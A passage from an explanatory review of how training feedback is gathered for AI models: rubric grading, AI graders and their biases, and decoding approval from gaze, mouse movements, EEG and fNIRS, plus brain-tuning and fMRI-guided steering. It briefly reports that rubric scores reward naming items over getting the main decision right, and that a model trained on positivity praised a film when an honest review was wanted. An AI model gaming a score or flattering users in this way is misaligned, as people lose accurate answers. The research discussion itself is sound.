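A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the rubric score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training a model on that score would reward it much more for mentioning relevant items than for getting the main decision right.

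In the same study, however, AI graders that saw no rubric mostly favoured the rubric-trained model in dialogue and almost always favoured it in writing. To address the failures of rubric training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

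### When AI provides the labels

Expert labels are slow to collect. To test each language model, Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each of three attempts at 220 tasks, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Their automated grader was faster and cheaper. It agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

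AI graders do even better when experts have written the criteria. On *PRBench*, the best graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On *MKA*, the automated grader matched human raters on 96.2 per cent of verdicts.

They are less reliable about how good something is overall. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks correlated best with the assistants', at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. GPT-6 Sol's were 48 points lower. The AI graders used a slightly different rubric and didn't see what happened when the students' code ran. A harsh grader can still be useful for training if it ranks replies correctly, but it is unsuitable for deciding who passes.

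Some AI verdicts depend on things that shouldn't matter. Jha found that three AI graders reversed between 24 and 45 per cent of their choices when the two replies swapped places, so developers should always test both orders. All three also agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, so a developer who replaces experts with an AI grader may get judgements closer to the crowd's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the wording of a criterion alone predicts an AI grader's verdict better than chance. Some of this effect is harmless, because demanding criteria are harder to meet, but it is a good reason to try several wordings.

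AI models have had more trouble deciding what to look for in an answer. *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be difficult, often because the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 58 per cent of the time with its own rubrics and 85 per cent with ones written by people. The gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven models tested, and generating more rubrics didn't close it. Newer models may do better.

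One request was for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The AI rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer with a made-up rate of 3 per cent scored higher than a request for the rate.

Other results are more favourable to AI-written rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench, those trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. Models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent when the rubrics were based on a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when they were not. An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing a good reference answer as by writing the rubric.

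It can also make sense for experts to share the work with a language model. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer, an expert rewrote and weighted the criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. Experts may correct what is in the draft without noticing what is missing. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a good safeguard: experts wrote their own rubrics before they judged the AI ones. They still rated every AI rubric as acceptable or mainly acceptable. If the tutor did the same, she could compare her rubric with the AI model's and see whether it had left out the question about a half.

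## Inferring approval from gaze, faces and brain signals

Comparisons and rubrics require the tutor to stop and give a verdict, but she also reacts while she reads. She rereads one sentence, frowns at another and scrolls past a third. Some researchers try to infer approval from such reactions, so that people would only have to look at a model's output.

Most of their systems follow the same steps:

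1. People read or watch outputs while a webcam, mouse log or brain sensor records their reactions.
2. The researchers label some of the recordings as a calibration set, using people's own verdicts or a task with known mistakes.
3. They train a decoder to predict the labels from the recordings.
4. People look at new outputs without rating them, and the decoder supplies the ratings.
5. The developer uses the decoded ratings in training, for example to mark the better reply in each pair for direct preference optimisation.

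Suppose the tutor rates 200 replies as good or bad, and the decoder learns to predict her ratings with 70 per cent accuracy. She then reads 2,000 more without rating them, which gives the developer 2,000 labels, about 600 of them wrong. More reading will help cancel out the decoder's random mistakes, but not a consistent bias, such as the decoder favouring long replies because she reads them slowly.

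The calibration set also limits what the decoder can learn. If the labels are the tutor's ratings, training pushes the decoder to predict those ratings, even when her first reaction to a reply was the better judgement. Implicit feedback can therefore save her work, but it doesn't automatically capture judgement that she can't express.

### Why not just ask?

Only 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, according to a figure cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Those users may want different things from everyone else, and asking for feedback more often can make people less satisfied with a service. Paid experts will give a rating whenever asked, but each rating takes time and interrupts their reading.

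Search engines dealt with a similar problem by learning from clicks. If people skip the first result and open the second, the second probably looked more useful. A chatbot's answer rarely contains anything to click, so researchers have looked for other signs of approval.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues had 59 crowdworkers ask chatbots 1,336 questions, on topics chosen to be familiar but not well known. For 695 of these, the worker saw two models' answers side by side and picked the better one. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse pointer's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which part of which answer they were looking at.

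The researchers turned each log into measurements, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the worker's choice.

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question and answers | 55% |
| Lengths and gaze | 61% |
| Lengths and mouse movements | 63% |
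| Lengths, gaze and mouse movements | 64% |

The random forest was given the lengths of the question and answers but not their wording, yet it predicted choices better than reward models that had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had only the text, predicted 53 per cent of the choices correctly. The wording was of little use here, probably because both answers were usually decent and the workers didn't know the topics well.

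The 64 per cent figure may be a little too high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the pairs, including those later used to test the decoder. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 per cent. Some measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their choices, so the mouse log may partly have recorded them giving their answers.

Mouse movements helped most with long answers. These didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the pointer into a box to scroll through the answer. The pointer then showed which answer they were reading and closely followed their gaze. With short answers, the pointer could sit anywhere, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

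Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Both are reasonable clues to preference, but a worker may also read a terrible reply to the end out of curiosity about its faults. Page layout also affects reading time, since workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, which makes the problem harder. Chang and colleagues' decoder explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in workers' 1-to-5 ratings of single answers. It did better at predicting whether a worker preferred an answer to the previous one in the conversation, with 63 per cent accuracy on 248 examples.

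The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models. Their version of direct preference optimisation gave more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after training.

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' actual choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from wording | 0.12 |
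| Predictions from lengths, gaze and mouse movements | 0.19 |
| Predictions from lengths and mouse movements | 0.35 |

The most accurate decoder didn't produce the best models. Chang and colleagues suspect that training picked up noise in the webcam's gaze estimates. The workers' actual choices came without a confidence level, so the researchers had to use a different training method for them. Because of this difference, we can't conclude that mouse movements are better than asking people.

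### Why someone has to keep reading

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the decoder that uses mouse movements can't score a reply until somebody has read it. This seriously limits its use in reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps writing new replies. If the model writes 16 replies to each of 1,000 questions, people have to read 16,000 replies, which takes about 267 hours at a minute each. They then have to read new replies for the next round of training.

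A developer could collect the signals once and train on the decoded choices, as Chang and colleagues did. Those choices cover only the replies readers saw, so they don't help when training leads the model to write something very different. The developer could instead use the decoded choices to train an ordinary reward model, which could score new replies without anyone reading them. But that reward model would learn the decoder's mistakes as well as the readers' preferences.

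An earlier project, *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), predicted readers' gaze instead of measuring it. It used models trained on eye-tracking recordings to estimate how long people would look at each word of a text, then added these estimates to a reward model based on Llama 3. The reward model's accuracy rose from 65.9 to 70.2 per cent on one set of human preferences and from 54.7 to 62.3 per cent on another.

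The estimates come entirely from the text, so they can't reflect what a particular reader thought of a reply. They would be the same whether the tutor loved it or hated it. They may have helped the reward model by indicating which words people generally find difficult or important.

For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they compared pairs of chatbot answers. Participants read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. They could skip some questions if they felt they didn't know enough to judge the answers.

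### Facial reactions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching a computer-controlled agent do a task imperfectly, then trained a neural network to connect the viewers' facial reactions to what had just happened in the task. From new recordings, the network could infer which events earned more reward. It could also use live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour, and it could evaluate a robot's movements in a different task.

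This worked because the task already had a reward, so the researchers could label which events were good for the network, assuming viewers wanted the agent to succeed. A tutor's face is harder to label. When she smiles at a reply, only she knows whether she is smiling because it is kind or because it is absurd.

### Brain responses to mistakes

When people notice a mistake, their EEG briefly shows a change called an error-related potential (ErrP). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), ErrPs appeal to people who train robots because they are automatic and involuntary. A viewer can give feedback by watching the robot, without pressing a button. However, most systems have used ErrPs only as a yes-or-no signal, and many need new calibration for each person.

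In a 2016 experiment, people watched a cursor jump around a grid with a target in one corner, and researchers decoded from EEG whether each jump fitted the goal. The brain response was larger the further a jump departed from what the viewer expected. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment to calibrate a decoder for "agreement". Two people each watched 534 jumps and silently judged whether each one was acceptable.

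The researchers took the EEG from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each jump and averaged it within each of nine 50-millisecond windows. With 64 electrodes, that gives up to 576 numbers per jump. The decoder learned to use those numbers to tell jumps towards the target from jumps away from it. It was right 67 per cent of the time for one person and 64 per cent for the other, both above the roughly 56 per cent needed to beat chance.

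The researchers then applied the decoders to a conversation. A chatbot spoke sentences that ended in an expected word, such as "soup" after a clause about chopping onions, or an odd one, such as "mold" as something a person could taste in soup. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to the final words. A cursor moves at a known instant, either towards or away from its target, whereas a listener's opinion of a sentence builds up over several words and depends on grammar, meaning and context. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that the decoder may therefore have learned a different kind of judgement from the one they wanted.

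ErrPs have had more success with robots, whose mistakes are easier to place in time. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023), the researchers calibrated a decoder to detect when a person saw a simulated robot make a mistake. They used the decoder's output to estimate a reward function, which helped train the robot. Three people gave feedback through EEG and three through a keyboard. These groups are too small for a reliable comparison, because one unusually attentive person could make either method look better.

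A decoder's alarms also become less reliable as the robot improves. Suppose a decoder catches 80 per cent of mistakes and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of correct actions. If half the robot's actions are wrong, 80 per cent of the alarms are right. If training cuts the robot's mistakes to 100 in 1,000 actions, the decoder raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31 per cent are right. A developer who punished the robot after every alarm would then mostly be punishing correct actions.

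### Blood flow while watching a robot

A group at Tufts University has tried to decode more than a yes or no from brain activity. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used an fNIRS headband to measure blood flow at the front of the brain in 25 people. The participants either watched or controlled a robot arm, a spacecraft landing on the moon, or the bird in the game Flappy Bird.

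When people were watching, the researchers made the agent fail on purpose by switching it from good actions to poor ones partway through. Everything after the switch was labelled "suboptimal" or "worst-case". Because blood flow responds slowly, the decoder used recordings of about five to seven seconds at a time, each with the label that applied at its end.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the decoder's alarms that are right with the share of real failures it catches. If both are 67 per cent, F1 is also 67 per cent. The table shows average F1 scores for two classes (good and bad) and for three (good, suboptimal and worst-case).

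| How the decoder was tested | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| On the one person whose data trained it | 79% | 75% |
| On the same group of people whose data trained it | 67% | 46% |
| On a new person | 49% | 29% |
| On a new person, after calibration with a fifth of their data | 55% | 41% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The decoder did no better than guessing when tested on a new person. Calibration helped, but 55 per cent is still a weak result for two classes. A developer using this method with 100 experts would need a labelled recording session with each of them.

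A new recording started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring recordings overlapped. If overlapping recordings were split between the training and test data, the higher scores, for familiar people, may be inflated. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), reported 77 per cent for two classes and 72 per cent for three, so the results seem to depend a lot on how researchers process the data.

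A more basic problem is that the labels marked the agent's performance, not the viewer's opinion. Poor performance was labelled "bad" even if the viewer hadn't noticed the spacecraft starting to drift off course, found the crash funny or had stopped paying attention. Participants did describe watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring. The worst robot behaviour also included abrupt movements and dropped blocks, which could affect a viewer's brain whether or not she disapproved. The results therefore show that brain signals differed when the agent did badly, but not that the decoder had found disapproval.

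### Using the decoder to train the robot

The group then tested whether these signals could help a robot learn. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot arm. A simulated arm had to find a cube, pick it up and put it in the right place. It learned from both its own attempts and the recorded ones, and the decoder's output for the recorded actions could affect learning in three ways.

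The verdict could change the immediate reward for an action, how often the robot practised on that part of the recording, or the robot's Q-value for the action. The Q-value is the total reward the robot expects from that action and everything that follows. Reaching towards the cube may earn no immediate reward but still have a high Q-value, because it makes success more likely.

The researchers adjusted each quantity with this formula:

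new value = (old value + confidence × typical value for that verdict) × β

β controls the overall strength of the adjustment. Suppose β is 1, the robot values an action at 0.4, and the decoder is 70 per cent confident. If good actions are typically worth 0.5 and bad ones 0.1, a verdict of "good" raises the value to 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.75. A verdict of "bad" raises it only to 0.47. The robot therefore learns to favour the first action over the second.

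Altering the value estimates clearly helped the robot learn faster. Changing how often it practised on each recording helped a little, and altering the reward made almost no difference. Santaniello and colleagues think value estimates worked best because they influence the robot's choices most directly. The signals gave some benefit if the robot started using them when it was succeeding 20 per cent of the time, but none if it started later.

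The researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs to test whether those outputs explained the robot's advantage. The advantage shrank as they flipped more, so the robot was benefiting from correct outputs and not just from the extra adjustment.

But a verdict here counted as correct if it matched the label, and the labels again came from the agent's performance. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect what the participants thought. In this task, the researchers could have given the labels directly to the robot without recording brain signals. Brain signals would be more useful for tasks where no program can tell good actions from bad ones, such as tutoring, but a developer would then have to get the calibration labels from people.

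### Brain signals and film reviews

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tested whether EEG could help train a language model. It used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence was already labelled positive, neutral or negative.

The researchers first paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence in each pair as preferred. Then they trained a decoder based on Llama 3 to give the positive sentence a higher score, using the same preference formula as an ordinary reward model. For each word, the decoder received the text and 840 numbers from the EEG recorded while people looked at that word. Finally, they used the decoder's choices on sentences it hadn't trained on to train another language model with direct preference optimisation.

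To see whether the EEG mattered, they also trained one decoder on text alone and another on text with random numbers in place of the EEG.

| Input to the decoder | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The decoder would get 20.7% of pairs wrong with text alone and 17.1% wrong with text and EEG. Random numbers made it worse, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the decoder more numbers. A second version of Llama 3 showed the same pattern, with a gain of 2.5 percentage points from EEG. The recordings therefore probably contained information about the sentences that these decoders weren't getting from the text.

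It is less clear what in the EEG helped the decoder. The measurements depended on when people looked at each word, so they may reflect how long or unusual the words were. That could help a decoder interpret the text even if the recordings contained nothing about the reader's opinion. Replacing each sentence's EEG with real EEG from another sentence would be a stricter test than using random numbers, because the replacement would still have the general characteristics of brain recordings.

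Most of the decoder's accuracy also came from the text. It was 83 per cent accurate with EEG and would score 79 per cent without it, so a developer who heard only the first figure might overestimate what the EEG adds. A better language model might get the remaining sentences right from the text alone, which would make the EEG unnecessary. Harada and Oseki say that the method may not help with larger models.

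Above all, the labels described the sentences, not the readers' reactions to them. The readers' task was to judge whether each review was positive. If someone read "a smart, witty film" about a film she hated, the sentence still counted as preferred. The decoder therefore learned to recognise praise rather than the reader's approval.

The trained language model produced positive film reviews about as reliably as a model trained on people's explicit ratings of sentiment. But when the researchers gave it the start of a negative review, a question about whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on its subject, it answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the cast. The researchers had trained it to write positive reviews, but a reader who wanted an honest one would not have approved.

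### Decoding a person's own opinion

Other EEG studies have asked people for their judgements directly. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 130 AI-generated images each, with the prompts that produced them. Each person pressed a button to mark each image as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The best decoder predicted these judgements with 81 per cent accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending just before the button press.

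The researchers asked for each verdict twice and discarded the trials in which people changed their minds. This gave the decoder cleaner labels but removed the difficult cases, where a developer often most needs an expert. The decoder's accuracy varied between people, and it worked poorly for new people without personal calibration.

Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts to revise images, not to train a model. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the prompt and made another image, up to five times. They designed the system partly for people who can't easily speak or type because of conditions such as ALS, which gradually paralyses the muscles. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 per cent. However, they compared the final images only with the first attempts, so rewriting the prompts might have improved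 the images even if the system had chosen which ones to revise at random.

Researchers have also started to apply this approach to text. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) trained decoders on EEG from reading tasks designed to provoke moral judgements and error detection. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* studied reactions to chatbot answers and found that dissatisfaction went with an early, brief drop in fast brain activity, while satisfaction went with a later, longer rise in slow activity. If that pattern holds up, a decoder for text would need to follow a reader's reaction over time, whereas ErrP decoders look for a single response.

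Even when ratings are honest, a decoder could score well by detecting what is in an image rather than what the viewer thinks of it. If most people dislike images with six-fingered hands, for example, it could predict dislike whenever it detected that a viewer was looking at a strange hand. Researchers could test for this with images that divide people. If five of ten viewers like an image, a decoder that detects only the image's content would be right half the time. A decoder that did much better, without information about each viewer's general tastes, would be detecting something about the viewer's own opinion.

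A developer would still have to decide how much to rely on that opinion. Each decoded label carries far less information than its accuracy might suggest, and a person's first reaction may differ from what they would choose after some thought. The tutor can compare two replies in a few seconds, so asking her is probably still better than decoding her reactions.

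## Training models to match recordings of brain activity

Some researchers adjust a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, to match a person's brain activity. This uses the recordings more directly than decoding a verdict from them and training on that. For example, researchers could scan the tutor's brain while she reads a child's wrong sum, then try to make the model represent the mistake as she does, hoping that it would then respond as she would.

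### Proposals to learn from thought as well as behaviour

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and sends it to a computer. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) sketched three ways these devices might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Most of the ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

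The most ambitious approach is to train a model to imitate a person's recorded brain activity along with her words. A model trained on her words alone might reproduce them using concepts that no human has, and then fail in situations where its concepts and hers lead to different judgements. Brain data might push the model towards her way of thinking.

The essay also suggests using brain signals as a more detailed form of approval. A reader commented that people react to a text on many scales at once, such as how funny, gross or exciting it is, but can't report on 15 of them simultaneously. Developers would still have to work out which signal corresponds to which feeling, and the essay doesn't settle whether this would be better than asking for a rating from 1 to 10.

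The remaining idea is to use brain activity to learn people's values. Recordings of lessons may not show whether a tutor wants the child to think or wants to fill the time, and brain activity might help rule out one of these motives. The essay gives little detail on how this would work, and Hubinger's question about how much meaningful data 30 minutes of recording would yield was still unanswered.

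In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list fine-tuning on brain data among many ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One version is process supervision, which normally means giving a model feedback on its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. Here, the feedback would come from brain recordings. They hope that models which represent the world as people do will learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. They also warn that copying everything about the brain would copy human biases, so developers should choose which properties to copy.

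*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" and "chain of thought from human brain". Both would reserve scarce brain recordings for the training steps where they might help most. To capture values, Donoso suggests scanning several regions that respond to reward, confidence and effort, which might reveal more than a preference rating does. To capture reasoning, Donoso suggests scanning regions that track the rule a person is following and the alternatives to it. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, and the paper reports no experiment.

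### From "contains" to "can be used"

The argument behind all these proposals is that brain activity contains more information than behaviour. Donoso reasons that everything a person says or does on purpose starts in the brain, so a complete record of their brain activity would include all the information in their behaviour and much more.

That is plausible for a complete record of brain activity, but nobody has one. An fMRI scanner takes an image about every two seconds, and each voxel, a small cube of that image, covers a huge number of neurons. No scanner could recover the tutor's typed reply letter for letter. A real recording therefore misses some of what her behaviour shows, and may also miss the judgement the developer wanted.

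The extra information may also be useless. The tutor's brain activity reflects her sore back and the noise of the scanner as well as her view of the child. Even if the recording captures her judgement, a developer has to separate it from everything else. That is difficult because the same region can be active during different mental processes, and activity patterns vary from person to person, as Donoso acknowledges.

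Finally, the recording may contain nothing useful that the model hasn't already learned. A model trained on thousands of lessons may represent the fractions mistake well enough that a noisy recording of the tutor's brain activity doesn't improve it. Researchers therefore need to show that the recordings help more than the same amount of training on cheaper data, not just that the model resembles the brain or improved after training on recordings.

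### How brain-tuning works

The best-developed method is brain-tuning, which Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied to models that process spoken language. It works like this:

1. People listen to stories in an fMRI scanner. Moussa and colleagues used existing recordings of eight people, each of whom had heard 27 stories lasting 6.4 hours in total.
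2. The researchers match each brain image to the audio that came before it, allowing for the slow response of blood flow.
3. They play the audio to the speech model and average its output representations.
4. A simple added layer uses those averages to predict the activity in each voxel. The researchers keep only voxels that respond fairly consistently when the person hears the same story again, which leaves 30,000 to 50,000 per person.
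5. Training adjusts both the added layer and the speech model to reduce the squared error of the predictions.
6. The researchers test the model on stories and tasks it hasn't trained on.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the added layer predicts one voxel with this formula:

predicted activity = 0.3 × first number − 0.1 × second number

The prediction is 0.5. If the recorded activity is 0.8, the squared error is 0.09. Training could change the 0.3 and the 0.1, but that would only improve the added layer. Training can also use the recording to change the speech model itself, so that the same audio produces 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, which makes the prediction 0.8.

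### What speech models gained

Brain-tuning improved predictions of activity in the brain's language regions by about 30 per cent in two of the three families of speech model. The third, Whisper, showed no clear gain on this measure. All three got better at most practical tasks, such as choosing the right action for "Wake me up at eight o'clock". The exception was recognising emotions, where performance barely changed.

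Moussa and colleagues also trained models on other things to see whether the brain recordings mattered.

| What the speech model trained on | Effect on the practical tasks |
|---|---|
| fMRI that matched the audio | Improved most of them |
| fMRI from a different part of the stories | Usually made them worse |
| The story audio alone | Little change |
| Representations from a larger speech model | Usually helped less than matching fMRI |
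| Representations from the text model Llama 2 | Slightly better than matching fMRI on the two tasks that fMRI improved most |

The second row shows that the model learned something from the match between the brain recordings and the story. But the last row weakens the case that brain recordings offer something text can't. Llama 2 was trained without brain recordings, and its representations are far cheaper to collect.

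The gains were also smaller for larger speech models, but they grew with more brain data. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) therefore trained one model on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The researchers mapped the three brains onto a common template and had the model predict each person's activity in turn.

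The tuned model matched the original model's predictions of a new person's brain activity with about a fifth as much data from that person. With all the data, its predictions were up to 50 per cent better. Two other results show that the models learn more than the quirks of one scanner or listener. Tuning also improved predictions for 16 people in a different study who had heard a different story. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI helps to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain.

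On practical tasks, though, the brain-tuned model eventually matched but did not beat a model tuned on Llama 2. The patterns that carry over from three listeners to 16 strangers are presumably common to most people's brains when they follow a story. Those patterns are useful for understanding speech, but a developer who scanned the tutor would want to find what she does differently from other people.

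### Does a more brain-like model understand more?

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained small text models to become worse at predicting brain activity while still predicting words well. They trained comparison models the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order. Across more than 200 language datasets, the models trained to predict brain activity poorly generally did worse than the comparison models.

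This suggests the information that predicts brain activity also matters for language. But the models had already learned that information from text, before any scans were used, so the result doesn't show that recordings can supply more of it. Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity better. The trained models beat the comparison models every time, but did not always beat the original models, which had no extra training.

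A model can also predict brain activity for the wrong reason. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes text models that could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, without receiving any audio. Longer written words usually have more sounds when spoken, so the models could make these predictions from word length. When the researchers removed the models' information about word length, the models could no longer make the predictions. The researchers caught the mistake because neuroscientists understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Nobody understands the brain activity behind good tutoring nearly as well, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to spot.

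### Steering a model with recordings of reasoning

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, studied reasoning rather than listening. They used existing fMRI recordings of ten adults judging 70 logic problems true or false. The problems used made-up words so that general knowledge wouldn't help. In one problem, all blons are pink, all pink things are young, and Ken is a blon, so Ken is pink. People got 86 per cent right on average, and the ten language models got between 71 and 97 per cent.

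The researchers first checked how well the models' representations predicted activity in brain regions involved in reasoning. Because fMRI is noisy, the maximum possible correlation was only about 0.26. The researchers report that the models reached about 76 per cent of that maximum. The models' predictions therefore had a correlation of about 0.76 × 0.26 = 0.20 with the recordings, which accounts for 4 per cent of the variation.

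Even that correlation came in large part from distinguishing the two types of problem, which were about either categories ("all blons are pink") or order ("Ned is slower than Max"). Within a single type, the correlation was only about 0.08.

To connect a model to a brain, Xiao and colleagues used ridge regression. Like the added layer in brain-tuning, it predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation. It picks the weights that minimise:

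sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The second term keeps the weights small, and a larger λ shrinks them more. Without this term, the formula could fit the recordings perfectly and still predict new ones poorly, because a representation has thousands of numbers and there were only about 35 problems of each type.

They then looked for problems that the model got wrong and the person got right, and calculated how to change the model's representation so that the predicted brain activity looked more like the person's. This is the steering direction. In the two-number example, the prediction was 0.5 and the recording was 0.8, a gap of 0.3. Using squared error, one of the measures the researchers tried, the direction is the gap times each weight:

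change to first number = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

change to second number = 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03

The new numbers, 2.09 and 0.97, give a prediction of 0.53, a little closer to 0.8. Steering only shifts the numbers while the model is answering, whereas brain-tuning would change the model itself. The program repeats this step, within a limit on how far the representation may move, and checks whether the model's answer has changed.

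Steering this way corrected every mistake made by the six models tested. The fMRI recordings contributed something to this result. When the researchers replaced them with random data as a control, the same search worked much less often, especially when the representation could move only a short way. Signals from reasoning regions also worked better than signals from language regions.

It is harder to say what the recordings contributed. People answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the reasoning regions included the precentral gyrus, which helps control hand movements. The recordings may therefore have contained brain activity from the finger movement that gave the answer, which random data would not contain. A recording from another problem with the same answer would be a better control.

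### How the correct answer gets into the 100 per cent

The 100 per cent figure depends on knowing the right answers in advance. The researchers needed them to find the model's mistakes and to select the people who had avoided those mistakes. The search also used them, checking the model's answer every five steps, for up to 200 steps, and stopping once it was correct. Since the only options were true and false, changing a wrong answer always corrected it.

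A problem also counted as solved if the search succeeded with any one person's recording. Success rates for individual people ranged from 52 to 86 per cent. If eight people got a problem right and each of their recordings had an independent 52 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 99.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.48⁸ = 0.997). The chances aren't actually independent, but counting a success from any of several recordings clearly raises the total a lot.

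Xiao and colleagues also tried a similar search on problems the models had got right. At its widest limit, the search turned 37.6 per cent of the correct answers into wrong ones. They had expected some of these errors, because a person's brain activity doesn't necessarily point further towards an answer the model already has.

This would be a serious problem for a developer with no answer key. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the developer keeps every change the search produces. If the search corrects 70 per cent of the 20 mistakes but spoils 37.6 per cent of the 80 correct answers, the model gains 14 right answers and loses 30, so its total falls from 80 to 64.

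The 100 per cent therefore shows that brain recordings can help to find a change that flips an answer, but not that they can be used to decide which answers to flip. With the tutor, where there may be no agreed right answer, the researchers wouldn't know which recordings to use or when to stop.

### The gains on new problems

Tests on new problems are more informative because the search can't use their answers. When the researchers averaged the successful directions and applied the average to new problems, four of the six models improved. Random directions didn't help.

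They also fine-tuned two versions of each of the ten models. One was trained only on the correct answers to the original problems. The other was also trained to make its representations predict the brain activity of people who had answered correctly. This comparison is fairer because both versions were trained on the correct answers. On new problems of the same types, adding brain data improved results by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points across models.

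The headline gain of 13 points comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on "if P then Q" problems, a type that wasn't in the training data. The researchers trained each version five times. The best run with brain data scored 83.7 per cent, and the best without it scored 70.5 per cent. Comparing best runs favours whichever method varies more from run to run, so the average gain of 2.2 points is a better guide to what a developer could expect.

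Training the model to match random data instead of fMRI also beat training on answers alone, though by less than real fMRI did. Some of the 2.2 points therefore probably came from the extra training objective rather than the brain data. Using the correct answers as the extra signal to match worked no better than random data, so it is less likely that the brain data helped only by leaking the answer.

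The method also worked on a second set of recordings, taken from 20 people as they compared pairs of images. The models read descriptions of the images. Steering corrected about 80 per cent of the models' mistakes, and fine-tuning with brain data again beat fine-tuning on answers alone.

These improvements are small but real, though developers hardly need them on these tasks because a program can generate endless logic problems with correct answers. When the researchers added up to 192 such problems to Mistral-7B's training, the version with brain data still did better, so the recordings may add something that more answers don't. But everyone who reasons correctly about these problems reaches the same conclusion, so the experiment doesn't test whether brain data can teach a model a judgement on which competent people differ.

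### When the recordings were of moral judgement

Moral judgement is closer to what a developer would want to capture, but the evidence so far is negative. One group of researchers used fMRI recordings of people who had read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated them on a four-point scale. The researchers fine-tuned four language models to predict this brain activity and to answer questions from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios with agreed answers. They then compared these models with ones trained on ETHICS alone.

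The brain data produced no consistent improvement. The largest gain, 2.5 percentage points for one model, was within the margin of error.

The models didn't get better at predicting brain activity either, so the training never achieved the resemblance to the brain that was supposed to help. If it had, and the models had still given the same moral answers, that would be evidence against the whole idea.

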